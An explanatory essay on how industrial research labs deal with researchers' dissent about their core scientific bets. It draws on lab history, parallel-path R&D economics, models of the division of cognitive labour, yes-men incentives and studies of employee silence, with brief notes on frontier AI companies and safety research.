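# How industrial research labs handle internal disagreement about their core scientific bets

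## What is a research lab's core bet, and what counts as disagreement about it?

An industrial research laboratory is a research organisation that a company owns and pays for. Its managers usually have to commit most of their people and money to a few scientific approaches years before anyone can know whether they will work. Some of the researchers doing the work think the choice is wrong. How managers treat that disagreement affects how soon they notice a failing programme, and whether the people who saw the failure coming still work there. Sociologists have studied relations between scientists and managers in such labs since the 1950s. The subject now also matters in artificial intelligence (AI), because a few companies build the most capable systems and do much of the research on keeping them safe.

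### The industrial laboratory

American electrical companies borrowed from German chemical firms' long tradition of industrial research. General Electric (GE) opened its research laboratory in 1900 under Willis Whitney, a chemist recruited from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Eastman Kodak followed in 1912, the telephone company AT&T established Bell Laboratories in 1925, and the chemical company DuPont began a programme of fundamental research in 1927. According to the historian Martin in *The Age of Industrial Laboratories*, many of these labs stood apart from production and employed trained scientists and engineers. They faced little pressure for short-term profit because their parent companies expected to last and to use the results even decades later. Some grew very large. Kodak's lab had 20 people shortly after it opened and 1,175 in 1955.

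*Industrial R&D in transition* (Anderson and Butler, 2009), which draws on interviews with more than 130 people at 15 companies, describes how many firms paid for a central lab after the Second World War by charging their business divisions a kind of tax. GE levied such a charge from 1946. The lab's director received most of the budget without conditions, and one researcher who arrived in the 1960s recalled a first manager who spent 30 years at GE without visiting a business division. By 1986 many of the divisions were asking what they got for their money. Walter Robb, a new head of research, limited the company's contribution to about a quarter of the lab's funding, for overheads only, and made researchers get their project money from the divisions. Projects then became smaller and shorter.

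Which bets a lab can make depends partly on where its money comes from. Under a levy, a research director can back an approach for many years even if no division wants it. When the divisions pay project by project, each divisional manager has something close to a veto, and long-term bets become hard to make. Companies have gone back and forth between the two. By 2003 GE was again paying for longer-term work, and roughly half of the lab's money came from the divisions. *History of Physicists in Industry* (Anderson and Butler, 2008), the full report on the same interviews, concluded that industry had no consensus on how to conduct research and might never reach one.

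### Core bets

A lab's core bet is a scientific or technical approach to which it commits a large share of its people and money before knowing whether it will work. GE hired its early researchers to improve the incandescent lamp, and they succeeded when William Coolidge, who joined in 1905, developed a way to make tungsten filaments. A later GE programme to control plant breeding through mutations caused by radiation failed. Bell Labs built up expertise in quantum theory when most American universities had no quantum theorists, and its physicists invented the transistor in 1947.

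When a lab commits to a bet, it rarely has enough evidence to know whether the bet is a good one, mainly because most of that evidence has to come from the programme itself. The lab can run small trials first, but an approach that works on a small scale may fail on a large one, and an approach that looks poor after six months may need six years. Once the lab has hired specialists in one approach and bought the equipment for it, its staff learn a great deal about that approach and very little about the alternatives.

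In practice, managers often base decisions on how strong an argument is. A research manager at IBM told Anderson and Butler that from the 1990s on, researchers there needed a "story" about how their work might one day matter to the company. The payoff could be "way out there somewhere", so Charles Bennett's work on quantum computing was acceptable. People who could not come up with an adequate story had to leave. Two competent researchers can hear the same story and disagree widely about how likely it is to come true.

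### Three disagreements that people confuse

Dissent here means a researcher's stated disagreement with the lab's chosen approach or with a decision that follows from it. Disagreement that a researcher keeps private does not count. The term covers some quite different disputes.

A battery company's lab might put two thirds of its staff on a ceramic electrolyte, the material that carries charge inside the cell. If one chemist thinks the ceramic will always crack after a few hundred charges and wants the lab to go back to polymers, the disagreement is about whether the approach will work.

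A physicist in the same building expects the ceramic to work well. But the company wants it for luxury sports cars, and she thinks the lab should develop cheap storage for power grids. She disagrees with the company about whether the goal is worth pursuing.

A safety engineer's tests show that crushed cells give off a poisonous gas. He doesn't object to the ceramic or the cars, but he wants the company to delay the launch. The managers accept his measurements and think a warning label is enough. They disagree with him about whether a finding about harm should change what the company does.

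More charging tests could in principle settle the chemist's objection, but not the physicist's. The safety engineer already has his measurement, and the remaining dispute is over how much risk is acceptable and who gets to decide. These kinds of dispute are easy to confuse, and real disputes often combine them. A manager who mistakes the chemist's doubts for a lack of enthusiasm about the product may stop listening to the evidence, and a researcher who dislikes the product may find it safer to say that the ceramic will not work.

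The sociologist Robert Merton made a similar division when writing about intellectuals in bureaucracies. According to *Young Scientists and Their Work* (Merrick, 1975), a doctoral thesis that reviews this literature, he expected conflict over the aims of their projects, the methods and the use of the results. He also thought most of them would become "technicians", who leave the goals to policy-makers and advise only on the means. A lab of such technicians could still argue fiercely about whether an approach will work, but its managers would hear much less about whether the goal is worthwhile or what to do with an awkward finding.

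### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual vocabulary for what a dissatisfied person can do comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about decline in firms, organisations and states. Exit means leaving, as when a customer stops buying or a member quits. Voice means trying to change things by complaint, argument or protest. Loyalty is an attachment to the organisation that makes people reluctant to leave and so more likely to use voice. A researcher may also stay and say nothing, for instance out of fear for their career.

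In the book, Hirschman generally treated exit as easier than voice, because voice takes time and effort and everyone can hope that somebody else will complain. In a follow-up essay under the same title, Hirschman (1980) concluded that he had underrated voice, especially where nobody yet knows how to supply what people want. The supplier then needs to learn, and voice gives "rich and detailed" information where a silent exit gives almost none. Hirschman had day care and psychiatry in mind, but a lab with an unproven approach is in a similar position. A director learns at most from a resignation that somebody was unhappy, while a researcher who stays and argues can point to the assumption that looks wrong and propose an experiment to test it.

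Exit can hide discontent. If dissatisfied customers switch between equally poor suppliers, each supplier gains customers as fast as it loses them and has no reason to notice a problem. Researchers who move among a few labs that have all made the same core bet could leave those labs similarly unaware of their discontent.

Hirschman also expected people to use voice on matters of public interest. Customers who dislike the taste of a food buy something else, but they protest if it is a health hazard. By that reasoning, people in a lab should argue more openly about harm than about method. This may not hold, though, because Hirschman's examples here are customers and shareholders, who don't depend on the company for a salary.

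### What sociologists expected and what they found

Mid-century sociologists expected considerable conflict between scientists and the companies that employed them. They argued that universities taught scientists to value open publication, the freedom to choose their own problems and knowledge for its own sake, while companies wanted secrecy, coordination and profit. William Kornhauser's *Scientists in Industry* (1962) presented this as a problem of authority, because executives have to coordinate research with the rest of the company and scientists need professional autonomy to do original work. Kornhauser thought this difference would lead to "struggles for power" as well as conflicts over values (quoted in Merrick).

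In *The scientist in American industry* (1960), Simon Marcson began from the same opposition but put more weight on adjustment. Merrick describes Marcson's study of the central research laboratory of a large electronics firm, where scientists and the organisation adapted to each other in a process Marcson called "acculturation". Marcson claimed that the lab changed the scientists more than they changed the lab.

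La Porte (1965), in *Conditions of Strain and Accommodation in Industrial Research Organizations*, looked for seven possible sources of strain between scientists and managers in one industrial laboratory and found only two. La Porte attributed this partly to the lab's structure, which kept major functions separate and had ways to neutralise the constraints that outside demands would otherwise have placed on research. La Porte also credited the similar backgrounds and attitudes of the scientists and managers.

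La Porte also hypothesized that management filters out uncertainty, so scientists see their working environment as more stable than their managers do. This hypothesis matters more for core bets than the count of strains does. If it is right, a calm lab is poor evidence of a sound programme, because the scientists may not know how precarious the programme is.

One laboratory is thin evidence. La Porte and Wood (1969), in *Functional Contributions of Bootlegging and Entrepreneurship in Research Organizations*, surveyed scientists in three labs of about 4,000 people each, one of them industrial. They held that scientists and managers have potentially conflicting goals but that the conflict seldom becomes explosive. They cite the 1965 study for this, so it is not really independent support. Their survey also showed that scientists identified only moderately with their organisations' goals, which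 sounds more like tolerance than agreement.

Better evidence came from Britain, where Merrick collected questionnaires from 357 final-year doctoral students in physics and chemistry, and later interviewed 40 scientists about a year into industrial jobs. The scientists accepted commercial aims and reported no clash of values. Their jobs had not changed their values, because the students who went on to academic careers had been no more attached to the supposed ethos of pure science than those who went into industry.

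Kornhauser expected much more conflict than La Porte and Merrick found, and selection is one likely reason. Steven Box and Stephen Cotgrove, whose interviews covered ten chemical and pharmaceutical companies, argued that the scientists most committed to open science tend not to go into industry. The theorists' evidence was also weak. Norman Ellis reviewed their work and showed that they often cited one another's impressions instead of systematic data. He then found no value conflict among some 400 scientists and engineers. Country may also have played some part, since most reports of conflict were American and the studies by Ellis and Merrick were British.

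Observers may also have mislabeled the conflicts they saw. *Professional Pluralism in an Industrial Organization* describes the conflict as one between specialist management groups, such as engineering and manufacturing, that compete for limited resources. It says people have often described these specialist interests as professional ones. *Work roles and careers of R&D scientists* (2005), however, still treats the tension between scientific objectives and industrial goals as a central problem in managing research.

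For a 1971 study that Merrick also describes, Barry Barnes interviewed 55 science graduates after they had gone into industry. They did not mind that the company chose their projects or controlled their costs, but they objected to technical direction that was not grounded in knowledge, and this sometimes brought them into conflict with their superiors. Scientists can evidently share a company's goal and still dispute how to reach it.

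Most of these studies looked for strain over values, which is closest to disagreement about the goal. They found little, but scientists may still have disagreed about whether an approach would work. The people Barnes and Merrick interviewed were also new to their jobs, probably too new to have had much say over a core bet or to have seen one fail.

### Terms for the AI cases

AI companies make core bets too, and describing them requires a few terms. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use language models to answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks. A frontier AI company, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, trains the most capable general AI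 models.

AI safety research tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour their developers did not intend. One branch, interpretability, explains a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the network's computation, and its main method, the sparse autoencoder, came into doubt between 2025 and 2026. Other safety researchers read a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, to find out what the model is doing. This helps only to the extent that the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

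## How many competing approaches should a lab pay for?

When a lab's researchers disagree about which approach to a goal will work, the lab can fund several at once until the evidence favours one. Economists call this the parallel-path strategy. Whether the money spent on the losing approaches is wasted depends mostly on how much the lab learns from cheap early work and on how different the approaches are.

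### Poor estimates and cheap tests

The best-known argument for parallel paths came from economists at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, who had noticed how badly planners predicted the outcome of development projects. Marshall and Meckling (1962), in *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, compared the earliest and latest estimates of production cost for 22 military aircraft and missiles. The latest estimate was on average 6.5 times the earliest, or between 2.4 and 3.2 times after corrections for inflation and the size of the production run. Contractors had a reason to guess low because the Air Force usually covered their costs, however high, so commercial labs may do better. The errors ranged from almost nothing for some cargo planes to more than tenfold for one missile, so a manager could not rely on the estimates even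 to rank the options.

Klein's *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (1962) drew partly on the same evidence and added about fifty case studies. Of six fighter planes, four ended up with a different engine from the one planned, and five needed extensive changes to the airframe. Only one kept both its planned technology and role.

Poor estimates alone don't justify parallel paths. If a lab has to spend the full $100 million to find out whether a design works, Klein argued, it may as well back the design that looks best on paper. If $15 or $20 million would settle most of the doubt, it should start several designs and eliminate them one by one. Klein thought most projects were of the second kind. In jet engine programmes that could cost more than $150 million, a preliminary model cost $5 to $15 million and predicted the finished engine's performance much better than a design study did.

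Richard Nelson, also at RAND, turned the idea into a calculation in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) and again in a 1961 article. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes through Nelson's main example, in which an air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40 percent chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it is a poor one, which needs $100 million and 50 months. The air force can build several prototypes at once and then finish only one, choosing a good design if it has found any.

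| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost if each month is also worth $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |

The second prototype costs $10 million, but it raises the chance of finding a good design from 40 to 64 percent. That saves an average of $12 million in the later stage, so two prototypes are cheaper and faster than one. A third is worth building only if the air force will pay more to finish sooner.

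Scherer points out that Nelson left out an option. The air force could build one prototype, and build another only if the first disappoints. With up to three attempts, this costs $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but it takes 65.7 months. Parallel paths mainly save time, so they make most sense when the result is valuable and delay is expensive. Scherer also found that the best number of attempts rises as each one's chance of success falls. In one of his examples, each attempt costs $1,000 and has a 1 percent chance of success, and a success would bring in $25,000 a year. A lab that has to run all its attempts in the first year should make 108 of them, and it would still fail a third of the time.

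The atomic bomb project is the usual real example of funding competing approaches. In 1942 the US government was supporting five ways of producing the material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million. According to the Nuclear Museum, James Conant, who oversaw the research, refused to drop any method until it was clearly inferior, although his own committee pleaded with him over the resources this would take. Scherer notes that the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, so a lab that backed only the leading method then might have chosen them, but the project cancelled its centrifuge plant within a year. Few companies, however, have a wartime government's budget or urgency.

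### When all the approaches share an assumption

In his calculation, Nelson assumes that the prototypes are independent, so the failure of one does not change the others' chances of working. If a lab funds three independent approaches, each with a 20 percent chance of working, the chance that all three fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent, and the chance that at least one works is 49 percent.

Suppose the battery lab from the previous section funds three recipes for a ceramic electrolyte. All three need ceramic to survive thousands of charges, and there is an even chance that it can. If it can, each recipe has a 40 percent chance of working, and if it can't, they all fail. Each recipe still has a 20 percent chance on its own, so a manager who reviews the projects one at a time will see no difference from the independent case. But the chance that at least one works is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6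 × 0.6 × 0.6), or about 39 percent, and funding more ceramic recipes can't raise it above 50 percent.

A fourth ceramic recipe would add about 4 percentage points. A polymer battery that doesn't need the assumption would add 12 points if it also had a 20 percent chance of working, and even with an 8 percent chance it would add more than the fourth ceramic recipe. A lab can therefore do better by adding an approach that most of its staff think is worse.

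Because the ceramic recipes share an assumption, each failure also lowers the chances of the remaining ones. If two of three independent projects fail, the third still has a 20 percent chance. If two ceramic recipes fail, the chance that ceramic can work at all drops from 50 to 26 percent, and the third recipe's chance drops from 20 to about 11 percent. A manager who blames each failure only on the details of that recipe will keep funding ceramics for too long.

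Dissent is worth most when it challenges an assumption that several projects share, as long as the assumption is really in doubt and somebody can test it. A chemist who shows that one recipe is hopeless saves the lab the cost of that recipe, but one who doubts that any ceramic can last is questioning whether all three can work. If a test proves her right, the lab can move everyone to other work. If it proves her wrong, the chance that at least one recipe succeeds doubles to 78 percent, and the lab can go ahead with much more confidence. An objection to an assumption that is 99 percent certain is worth little, however many projects depend on it.

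In a real lab nobody knows these probabilities, and the assumption that attempts are independent may be hard to see. Scherer warns that they may not be independent when a single organisation runs them all and favours certain broad approaches. For example, a lab that has spent years hiring ceramics specialists will tend to think of ceramic alternatives.

### Who has to say yes

A researcher who wants to try an alternative usually needs someone's approval, so the approval rule affects which alternatives a lab tests. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1985; final version 1986) compares two rules. In a "hierarchy", a project needs approval from both of two reviewers, while in a "polyarchy" it needs approval from only one of them.

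Say that each reviewer passes 80 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones, and that they make their mistakes independently.

| Rule | Good projects that pass | Bad projects that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | 64% | 9% |
| Either can approve | 96% | 51% |

The two rules differ only when the reviewers split, so the choice between them depends on whether a project with a split review is worth funding. Here, 32 percent of good projects and 42 percent of bad ones get a split review. If half of all proposals are good, the lab should let either reviewer approve a project when a good one gains more than about 1.3 times what a bad one loses, and require both approvals otherwise. If only one proposal in ten is good, the gain has to be about 12 times the loss to justify funding on a single approval.

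The case for letting either of two reviewers approve a project is strongest for cheap early tests and weakest for building a factory. A small project that fails costs only its budget, while one that works may start a product line. Scherer reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations accounted for 48 to 93 percent of total profits in the samples studied.

Reviewers may also adjust their standards to the approval rule. Sah and Stiglitz showed that a reviewer who can approve a proposal alone should be stricter, because nobody will check the decision and some proposals have already failed elsewhere. As a result, in one version of their model with equal gains and losses, letting either reviewer approve is better when most proposals are bad, the opposite of what fixed standards would suggest.

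Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, conjectured that several layers of approval do the most damage to unfamiliar ideas, because even experts find such ideas hard to explain to each other and personal bias has more influence. Almost all the major office-equipment companies failed to see a market for photocopying, and Xerox was the exception. Examples like this offer limited support, because rejected ideas that later became famous are easier to find than the many bad ideas that reviewers stopped.

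The same arithmetic applies to stopping a project. If two managers must agree before a lab ends a project, either one can keep it going. If they were as accurate as the reviewers described above, 51 percent of bad projects would survive. Some drug companies have measured how well their own project reviews work, but Sah and Stiglitz's results are purely theoretical.

### How to divide the researchers

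Once a lab has approved two approaches, it has to decide how many people to put on each. The philosopher Philip Kitcher studied this problem for whole scientific communities in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). In his example, chemists can choose between two methods for finding the structure of an important molecule, and everyone agrees that the first is more promising. If each chemist sensibly picks the first method, nobody tries the second, and the community fails if the first doesn't work.

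Kitcher's simplest model has two methods, only one of which can succeed. The chance that a method succeeds with *n* people is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is its chance with unlimited effort and *k* sets how quickly extra people raise the chance towards *p*. Each new person adds less than the one before. If *N* people are available, the best number to put on the better method is (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / (2*k*), where *p*₁ is the better method's *p* and *p*₂ is the other's.

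Suppose a lab has 20 researchers, the two methods have limits of 50 and 30 percent, and *k* is 0.2. The formula assigns 11 people to the better method and 9 to the worse one, which gives a 70 percent chance of success. Assigning all 20 to the better method gives 49 percent. The last few people add almost nothing to that method's chance of success, but they could give the other method a real chance.

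A researcher can thus be right to work on an approach they agree is second best. Kitcher's example is the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physical arguments seemed to rule it out. Kitcher thought geology was better off for having a few such people, even if their choice looked irrational.

Kitcher also showed that ambition can produce a reasonable split without anyone planning it. If everyone working on the method that succeeds has an equal chance of winning a prize, some researchers will leave the crowded method for the one with fewer competitors. With the numbers above, they settle into groups of 14 and 6, and the chance of success is 68 percent, close to the best possible. This requires researchers to have a fair idea of the odds, which Kitcher admitted was an idealisation.

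An industrial lab may not get this benefit. If pay and promotion go to people on the core bet, ambitious researchers will tend to join it. Unlike Kitcher's chemists, a director can assign people to the second method, but the director then has to protect that smaller group deliberately.

### When everyone hears the same news

Researchers on different approaches usually learn of each other's results, and this can make them agree too soon. Zollman, also a philosopher, simulated this with a network model. Each simulated scientist repeatedly chooses between a familiar method, known to succeed 50 percent of the time, and a new one that succeeds 50.1 percent of the time. The scientists don't know whether the new method is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round they use the method they currently believe is better, then update their beliefs from their own results and those of the colleagues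 they are in contact with.

Some early runs of a new method will go badly by chance. If every scientist sees those results, they may all return to the familiar method, and then nobody will collect the data that could correct the mistake. If each scientist hears from only two neighbours, a few are likely to miss the bad news and carry on, and their later results can persuade the rest. Zollman (2007) concluded that less communication can make a community more reliable, but also makes it slower.

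Research on stomach ulcers looks like a real case of scientists giving up an idea that later turned out to be right. In the mid-twentieth century, they dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. In the usual account, which *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) examines, they did so because a large study by Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, suggested there were no bacteria in the stomach.

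Later simulations found that keeping scientists apart helps only under narrow conditions. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2016) reran the 2007 model with many other settings. For six scientists making 1,000 trials a round, the advantage of the sparse network shrank to about 2 percentage points when the new method's success rate was 51 percent, and to effectively zero from 53 percent upward. The advantage was larger when each scientist collected less data, but it appeared only on hard problems, with few researchers, little evidence and nearly equal options. A core bet may fit that description in its early years, but a lab can rarely tell whether it does. Rosenstock and colleagues advise against cutting communication as a general policy.

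They did find support for a broader claim, made explicit by Zollman (2010) in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, that groups do better if their members hold different views for a while. A group can keep its views diverse by communicating less or by having stubborn members, but if it does both, the disagreement lasts too long and the group does worse than if it had done only one. Simulations in Wu's *Better than Best* also support the broader claim, since groups whose members copied a better solution than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one available. A lab can act on this without hiding any results, by guaranteeing a second team enough money to continue through a run of bad ones.

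The organisation theorist James March found a similar effect inside single organisations in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). He distinguished exploration, the search for new possibilities, from exploitation, the refinement of what an organisation already does. Exploitation brings returns sooner and more reliably, so organisations drift toward it even when this harms them in the long run. In his simulation, employees gradually adopt the organisation's official beliefs, while those beliefs are revised to reflect the views of the employees who know better. When employees conformed quickly, the organisation ended up with less accurate beliefs, because they stopped disagreeing before it could learn from them. This suggests that a dissenting recruit's first years are valuable to a lab.

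### The case for concentration

A single large bet can still make sense, because some approaches don't work at all until enough people are working on them. In Kitcher's second model, progress is slow at first, speeds up once an approach has a critical mass of researchers, and then levels off. Suppose a lab has 12 researchers and three approaches, with maximum chances of success of 40, 30 and 20 percent. Each approach needs all 12 people to reach its maximum. If everyone works on the best one, the lab's chance of success is 40 percent. If they divide evenly between the best two, it is 35 percent, and if they divide evenly among all three, it falls to 23 percent.

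A rival approach also needs a critical mass of researchers. One person who leaves the main programme to pursue it without equipment may achieve too little to show whether it works, and managers may then mistake the weak result for evidence against it. Kitcher's remedy was a lab director who can move a whole team at once.

Concentration also helps with coordination. A team working on one approach can share tools and build on each other's results, and engineers designing a product need to know what it will contain. Sah accepts that central control can bring such gains, but adds that coordination takes time and that messages lose information on the way. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, stresses that scientists are difficult in practice to shift from one method to another, which is a reason not to keep specialists on an approach the lab expects to drop.

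The two cases are easier to reconcile if a lab treats funding as a series of decisions, which Weitzman, Newey and Rabin recommended for government research on synthetic fuels in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*. The lab can pay for several approaches while the tests are cheap, then put most of its people on one when the next stage needs a critical mass. In Scherer's calculations, spreading the attempts over two periods was substantially more profitable than making them all at once, and further periods added little. This strategy fails if the early tests can't distinguish between the approaches, or if the lab never chooses one and every team keeps going on a budget too small to succeed.

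The most profitable number of approaches for a company may still be lower than the best number for society. Scherer notes that this happens when an innovation benefits other people more than the firm that pays for it. Competitors can make up the difference if they choose other approaches. But Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, observed that rival labs often know the same problems and the same ways of attacking them. If they all back the same favourite, an industry of five labs may be exploring only one path. This is a particular concern in AI safety, where a few companies do much of the research.

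## Why do researchers keep doubts about the main programme to themselves?

Researchers who doubt their lab's main programme often have reasons to keep quiet. Suppose a chemist in a lab developing batteries with a ceramic electrolyte doubts that any ceramic can last. Her opinion may be the most valuable in the lab, but it doesn't help unless she shares it. The people who chose the ceramic also decide her pay and promotion, and she may think they would ignore her anyway. Managers who do hear such doubts have their own reasons to continue the programme.

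### Paying people to agree

Managers often have to judge a subordinate's work years before anyone knows whether it was right, and sometimes their own opinion is the only standard they have. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that this gives workers a reason to report whatever they think the manager already believes. In the model, this happens because the firm wants people to work hard but has no objective measure of whether they did, not because the manager enjoys flattery.

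Suppose a manager has to choose between two electrolytes and has a view that is right 70 percent of the time. A chemist who runs careful tests will be right 80 percent of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently. The manager can't check the tests, so the chemist gets a $10,000 bonus if her report matches the manager's view.

If she skips the tests and tosses a coin, her report matches the manager's view half the time. If she runs the tests and reports honestly, they match when both are right (0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent) and when both are wrong (0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percent), for a total of 62 percent. So the bonus rewards effort. But if she can guess the manager's view with 90 percent accuracy from remarks in meetings, she can report that guess and earn $9,000 on average instead of $6,200.

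The manager loses a lot of information when chemists report their guess about the manager's opinion instead of their own view. When an honest chemist agrees, the chance that the manager is right rises from 70 to 90 percent. When she disagrees, she is right 63 percent of the time, so the manager should switch. A report based on a guess leaves the chance at 70 percent. Worse, a manager who takes such reports as honest will become overconfident. Agreement from three honest chemists working independently would justify 99 percent confidence, and the manager can't distinguish it from agreement among three guessers.

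A firm can remove the reason to lie by dropping the bonus, but this also removes a reason to work. Prendergast showed that dropping it can still be the better choice. Ewerhart and Schmitz replied in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that the firm doesn't have to choose, because a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. Their objection to the theory is fair, but it is probably less reassuring to a researcher whose pay depends on an annual review by the person who championed the programme.

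Another objection is that managers in this model should hide their opinions until the reports are in. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* points out that real managers who surround themselves with yes-men usually make their views plain, and suggests they do this because they have bosses too. A senior executive may judge a manager by whether the manager and the staff agree. Managers can hardly hide their opinion of a core bet anyway, because the lab has hired people and bought equipment for the approach, so every researcher can guess management's view almost perfectly.

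In a laboratory experiment with 500 students in Lyon, people adjusted their opinions to suit whoever set their pay. Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2012), in *Ingratiation and Favoritism*, first asked the students for their opinions on art and public policy. In each round, three "workers" answered quiz questions, learned a "manager's" opinion on one of the topics and could then revise their own. The manager saw the scores and opinions and gave one worker 12 points and the others 5. Workers who initially disagreed with the manager moved closer in 57 percent of cases. They still did so in 32 percent of cases when a random draw decided the pay, so part of the effect is a preference for agreeing.

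Managers rewarded agreement, but less when they knew that workers could change their answers. When Robin and colleagues paid managers according to their workers' scores, the managers focused more on performance, but the workers kept adjusting their opinions as before. Workers changed their strongly held opinions less, which is some reason to expect a scientist who has studied a question for years to resist more than a student asked about a painting.

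### When the doubters have to do the work

Prendergast's subordinate only gives advice, but in *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (2009), by the economists Augustin Landier, David Sraer and David Thesmar, the subordinate has to carry out the decision. In their model, a manager sees evidence about which of two projects is the right one and picks one, then the subordinate decides how hard to work on it. The manager and the subordinate each have a favourite, and a project succeeds only if it is the right one and the subordinate puts in the effort. The manager therefore has to consider how the subordinate will react before choosing.

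A simplified example shows how this can make a manager take evidence more seriously. In it, either ceramic or polymer will work, with equal odds, and tests identify the right one 65 percent of the time. The manager prefers ceramic, valuing success with it at 10 and success with polymer at 7. The team puts full effort into a material it likes and 70 percent effort into one it doesn't, which lowers the chance of success in proportion.

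When the tests favour polymer, the manager's choice depends on which material the team likes. If the team likes ceramic, sticking with ceramic is worth 0.35 × 10, or 3.5, to the manager, and switching to polymer is worth 0.65 × 0.7 × 7, or about 3.2, so the manager ignores the tests. If the team likes polymer, sticking with ceramic is worth 0.35 × 0.7 × 10, or about 2.5, and switching is worth 0.65 × 7, or about 4.6, so the manager follows the tests.

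| | Team prefers ceramic | Team prefers polymer |
|---|---|---|
| Tests favour ceramic | Manager picks ceramic, 65% chance of success | Manager picks ceramic, 46% |
| Tests favour polymer | Manager picks ceramic, 35% | Manager picks polymer, 65% |
| Average chance of success | 50% | 55% |

In the full model, the team also works harder if it knows that the manager follows the evidence, because it then has more reason to believe in the chosen project. A team that shares the manager's taste for ceramic knows that the manager would have picked ceramic whatever the tests showed, so it learns nothing from the choice about ceramic's prospects.

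The first row of the table shows the drawback of dissent. When the evidence favours ceramic, the team's lack of enthusiasm cuts the chance of success from 65 to 46 percent. If people put only half their effort into a material they disliked, the average with the dissenting team would fall to 49 percent, and the company would do slightly better with a team that agreed with its manager. With the original numbers, a dissenting team helps only if the tests are right between about 59 and 67 percent of the time. Early evidence about a core bet is often roughly this reliable. Below that range the evidence is too weak to justify the lost effort, and above it even a manager with a like-minded team would follow the tests.

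Managers can take researchers' doubts into account only if they know about them. If the doubters keep quiet and work without conviction, their disagreement will slow the programme without improving the lab's decisions, and the manager won't know why progress is slow.

### What people say they hold back

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, who study management at New York University, popularised the term "organisational silence" for the widespread withholding of information about possible problems. *Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) offers a theory but no new data. It proposes that employees compare notes with colleagues, watch what happens to people who complain, and come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or useless.

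The often-quoted figures come from a later study, *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, for which Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 people who had full-time jobs and were taking a part-time business degree. Of these, 34 (85 percent) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important, and only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up. A single occasion is a low threshold for the 85 percent figure, and people who volunteer for an interview about talking to their bosses may have more to complain about than most.

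Another 27 percent could speak only to certain people or about certain issues. Most of them could discuss their own tasks and projects but not wider questions about the organisation. In a lab with the same habit, researchers might argue freely about why a cell cracked without discussing whether they should be working on ceramics. Among all 40 people, 22.5 percent mentioned staying silent about a disagreement with company policies or decisions, and 35 percent about problems with how the organisation worked or ideas for improving it.

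Worries about reputation and relationships were more common than fear of punishment. Thirty percent of respondents, who could give several reasons, worried about being labelled a "troublemaker" or "complainer", and 27.5 percent about damaging relationships they relied on. A quarter thought that speaking up would change nothing, and 22.5 percent feared retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion. One research engineer kept quiet to avoid offending a partner at the firm who gave him access to a lot of information. A chemist at a biotechnology company said that people who did an acceptable job and "never said anything controversial" would move up. Some former employees of OpenAI have also described fears of retaliation. A promise not to punish anyone would leave the other worries in place.

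Of the 34 who had kept silent, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also keeping quiet. If they were right, a manager learns very little from hearing no objections, even from a team of twenty. Each person may also take the others' silence as a sign that there is nothing to worry about, or that speaking up is risky.

Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, looked for the beliefs behind this caution. They began with interviews at a large corporation and then used a survey to check whether the same beliefs turned up elsewhere. In two further studies they built questionnaires for five of the beliefs and found that the answers helped predict silence beyond what other known factors explained. The beliefs, as From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012) lists them, can be put roughly like this:

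- The boss identifies with the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

People treat unwritten rules about when to speak up as common sense, and may follow them even under a manager who has never punished anybody. The rule that doubts need solid data behind them is especially awkward for a core bet, because a researcher who waits for conclusive data will speak only after the lab has spent most of the money. Waiting for data also looks like good scientific practice, so it is hard to recognise as self-censorship.

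*Why Employees Are Afraid to Speak* (2007) drew on interviews with nearly 200 people at a high-technology company. About half felt it was unsafe to speak up or challenge the usual way of doing things. They were more reluctant to suggest improvements than to report problems. In HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, Edmondson describes the logic of staying silent as "safe is better than sorry". Silence benefits the employee immediately and with certainty, while any benefit from speaking up is uncertain, comes later and goes mostly to the company.

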